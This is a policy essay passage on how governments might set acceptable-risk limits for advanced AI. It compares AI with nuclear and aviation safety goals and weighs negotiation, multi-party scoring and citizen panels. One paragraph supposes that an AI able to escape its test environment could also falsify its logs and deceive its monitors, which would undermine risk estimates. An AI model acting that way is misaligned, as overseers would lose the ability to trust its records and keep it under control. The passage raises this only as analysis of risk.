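Regulators of some other dangerous technologies have put a number on acceptable risk. After the Three Mile Island accident in 1979, the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission drafted safety goals, invited public comment, tested the goals and adopted them in 1986. One goal was that a nuclear plant should add no more than 0.1 percent to the risk of accidental death that people living nearby already faced. That risk was about five in 10,000 a year, so the plant could add about one in two million a year.

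Aviation regulators started from the accident record. Airliners had about one serious accident per million flight hours, and aircraft system failures caused roughly a tenth of them. Regulators assumed that an aircraft had about 100 possible failures that could destroy it, and limited each to one occurrence per billion flight hours.

Both limits compare a danger with one that people already accepted. Roussel and colleagues' moratorium model gives the winner of a race a 15 percent chance of losing control. If losing control killed everyone and the risk were spread over ten years, each person would face about a 1.6 percent risk of death a year, more than 30,000 times the nuclear goal. The 15 percent is only a survey-based guess, and AI may bring far greater benefits than a power station. Still, a government that accepted such odds would need to explain why it holds AI to a much looser standard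 than nuclear power.

A numerical limit is also of little use if nobody can check whether a system meets it. One aircraft would take more than 100,000 years to fly a billion hours, so engineers calculate the risk from the failure rates of separate parts. This method works best when the parts fail independently. An AI system capable enough to escape its test environment might also falsify its logs and deceive its monitors, so multiplying the failure rates of these three safeguards could badly understate the danger.

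### Whose standard counts

American strategies usually count a lasting lead over China as success. If Washington requires a lead of at least six months and Beijing will accept being at most three months behind, no gap satisfies both. Limits on risk are easier to reconcile. If Washington would accept a 1 percent yearly risk of catastrophe and Beijing only 0.1 percent, any risk below 0.1 percent satisfies both. Negotiators are therefore likely to make more progress on safety than on relative power, as long as they can find safety measures that don't change the balance of power much.

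Countries outside an AI race share its dangers but have no say in how much risk is acceptable. Suppose AI brings a benefit of 100 to each of two racing states and 20 to each of three others, with a 5 percent chance of a catastrophe in which every country loses 1,000. The expected loss is 50 per country, so on average each racing state gains 50 and each of the others loses 30. The five countries together still gain 10. Anthropic aims for its models' benefits to exceed their costs from the perspective of the world at large, but a race could meet that standard and still leave most countries worse off.

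A few third countries have leverage. The Netherlands is home to ASML, whose machines are needed to make advanced chips, and Malaysia and Brazil could refuse to host data centres. Most others can only complain, or try to protect themselves after the decision.

Future people can't complain about decisions made today. Wales has a Future Generations Commissioner to represent their interests, who can review public bodies' decisions but can't overturn them. A similar office for AI would have to guess what future people would want. Extinction would prevent them from existing, but a permanent dictatorship could also ruin their lives, so concern for them doesn't automatically favour "Cap now" over "Hedge".

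### Ways to settle on a standard

Negotiation is the most direct procedure. Anthropic recommends that third parties decide which developers have to make a safety case and whether that case is good enough, with countries aligning their rules. The objection is that the result will depend on who takes part in the negotiations. Developers have an interest in a standard they can already meet, and powerful states can refuse to sign unless the standard is weak. Negotiators may also settle on a midpoint between numbers that never had a technical basis, like the inspection quotas of 1963.

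Analysts could instead report how each policy does by several parties' standards. RAND's original demonstration did something similar by scoring strategies under several sets of values, some of which counted only rich countries and some the whole world. In this invented example, each number is how many of the four race structures lead to an outcome that the party would accept:

| Policy | Washington | Beijing | Third countries |
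|---|---|---|---|
| Race and deny | 2 | 0 | 1 |
| Cap now | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| Hedge | 4 | 2 | 2 |

Washington would choose "Hedge" if it looked only at its own column, but the other columns show that "Cap now" is more likely to win cooperation. The table doesn't determine how much Beijing's column should count. Washington's analysts would also have to guess what Beijing accepts, because Beijing would have a reason to exaggerate its demands if they asked.

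A third approach is a deliberative panel, in which randomly chosen citizens hear from experts before recommending a standard. This addresses the main weakness of polls, because members can ask what a 1 percent risk means and what people would have to give up to avoid it. Ireland used an assembly of 99 citizens and a chair to consider its abortion law, and voters approved a change in a 2018 referendum. Fortune (2026) quotes OpenAI's Chris Lehane as saying that safety frameworks should come through "democratic institutions", and a panel could help a legislature write such a framework.

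Panels depend heavily on the experts they hear, though, and AI experts disagree about the size of the danger far more than doctors disagree about most medical questions. The organisers also choose the question. A panel asked only how much risk to accept from American models might recommend a cap, while one asked only how to avoid Chinese domination might recommend racing. Including members from many countries would give third parties a voice, but the American and Chinese governments are unlikely to accept such a panel's decisions as binding or show it the secret test results it would need.
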